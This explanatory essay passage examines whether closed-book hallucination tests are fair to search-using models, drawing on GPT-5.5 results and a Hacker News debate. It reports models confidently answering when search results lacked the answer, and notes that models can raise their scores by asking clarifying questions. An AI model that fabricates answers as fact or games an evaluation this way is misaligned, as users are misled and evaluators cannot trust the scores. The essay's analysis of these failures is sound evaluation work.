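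The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* reports that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model when it came out in April 2026, but also one of the highest hallucination rates. The article calls the model a step backward in admitting uncertainty. But the hallucination rate doesn't measure judgment alone. Another Hacker News user pointed out that a model that misses only the hardest questions may find its remaining errors especially hard to recognize. A third user defended the rate because every model, however much it knows, fails on events after its training ended, and what matters then is how often it admits that it doesn't know.

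If closed-book overconfidence carried over to search, models with high hallucination rates should also be badly calibrated when they search. GPT-5.5 fits this pattern, since it had a hallucination rate of 86%, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 4.7, and was worse calibrated than Opus 4.7 on both BrowseComp-Plus and LoHoSearch. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was at least as well calibrated as Opus 4.7 on both sets, even though the user who compared Opus and GLM put its hallucination rate far above Opus 4.8's 36%. Three models are too few to settle the question, especially since the closed-book test counts refusals and the search tests use stated confidence.

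### Are closed-book tests fair to models built to search?

When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, a Hacker News user complained about its 86% hallucination rate. Another user, tedsanders, who mentions working at OpenAI in the same thread, replied with self-described "biased defenses". The main one was that the test has no web search, while OpenAI trains its models to use search in ChatGPT, in its coding tool Codex and in the version it sells to developers. In the same reply, tedsanders wrote, "I'd be curious to see hallucination rates with web search on."

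This objection is reasonable if the model does search when its memory is weak. In Wu and colleagues' tests, though, having search available didn't improve GPT-5.5's results, apparently because the model couldn't identify which names were worth looking up. It did much better on BrowseComp-Plus, where almost every question plainly requires a search.

Another objection in the reply was that the test counts only whether a model answers, so a model gets no credit for adding that it isn't sure. This is a flaw in the test, because such a warning could prompt readers to check the answer. But the objection probably doesn't excuse GPT-5.5, whose stated confidence was also far too high on LoHoSearch. A related complaint was that models can score better by asking clarifying questions, even if they would be just as likely to make up an answer once the user replied.

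The reply's two other defences are weaker. It noted that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, and a model that answers more questions correctly has fewer chances to be wrong. But GPT-5.5 still got 37% of all questions wrong, about twice as many as Claude Opus 4.8. The reply also reported steady improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5 on OpenAI's internal test, which uses ChatGPT prompts that had led to hallucinations. Choosing prompts because older models failed on them may make newer models look better. Still, those prompts come from real users, and most people don't usually ask a chatbot obscure questions with the internet turned off.

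Critics of this view point out that search isn't always available, which is also the reason OpenAI gave in 2025 for training GPT-5 to rely on its own knowledge. Tools also break, and a search engine can return pages that don't contain the answer. In that last case, a model that has learned to report error messages honestly may not get one. When Chandradevan and colleagues removed the relevant articles from an index, most models answered anyway.

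Jackson and colleagues add that a model needs knowledge to search well. For example, it has to recognize what an acronym means in context before it can write a useful query. Knowledge can also help a model notice that its search results are about the wrong thing, which GPT-OSS-120B failed to do when it looked up "Sky Blue".

They also argue that a model that judges its memory poorly will search when it doesn't need to and fail to search when it does. This applies only if the model, rather than the software around it, decides when to search. Doubt alone isn't enough to make a model search, since Mistral Small declined to answer many questions about recent news that it could have looked up.

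Jackson and colleagues suggest that models such as Claude Haiku 4.5, which know relatively little but often decline to answer, may be especially suited to using tools. Kale's results give this some support, since Haiku was right far more often when it chose not to search than when it couldn't search. But its caution about its own memory evidently didn't extend to search results. In Chandradevan and colleagues' experiment, it usually answered even when the results didn't contain the answer.

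How much closed-book judgment matters therefore depends on how often a model answers without a useful search. Suppose a model gets 5% of questions wrong after searching. If it answers one question in twenty from memory and gets 37% of those wrong, as GPT-5.5 did on *AA-Omniscience*, its overall error rate is 6.6%. With Opus 4.8's closed-book error rate of 19%, the overall rate would be 5.7%, and few users would notice the difference. If the model answers 30% of questions from memory, the overall rates become 14.6% and 9.2%. A model that picks easy questions to answer from memory would do better than this, but picking them well requires the judgment that closed-book tests are meant to measure.
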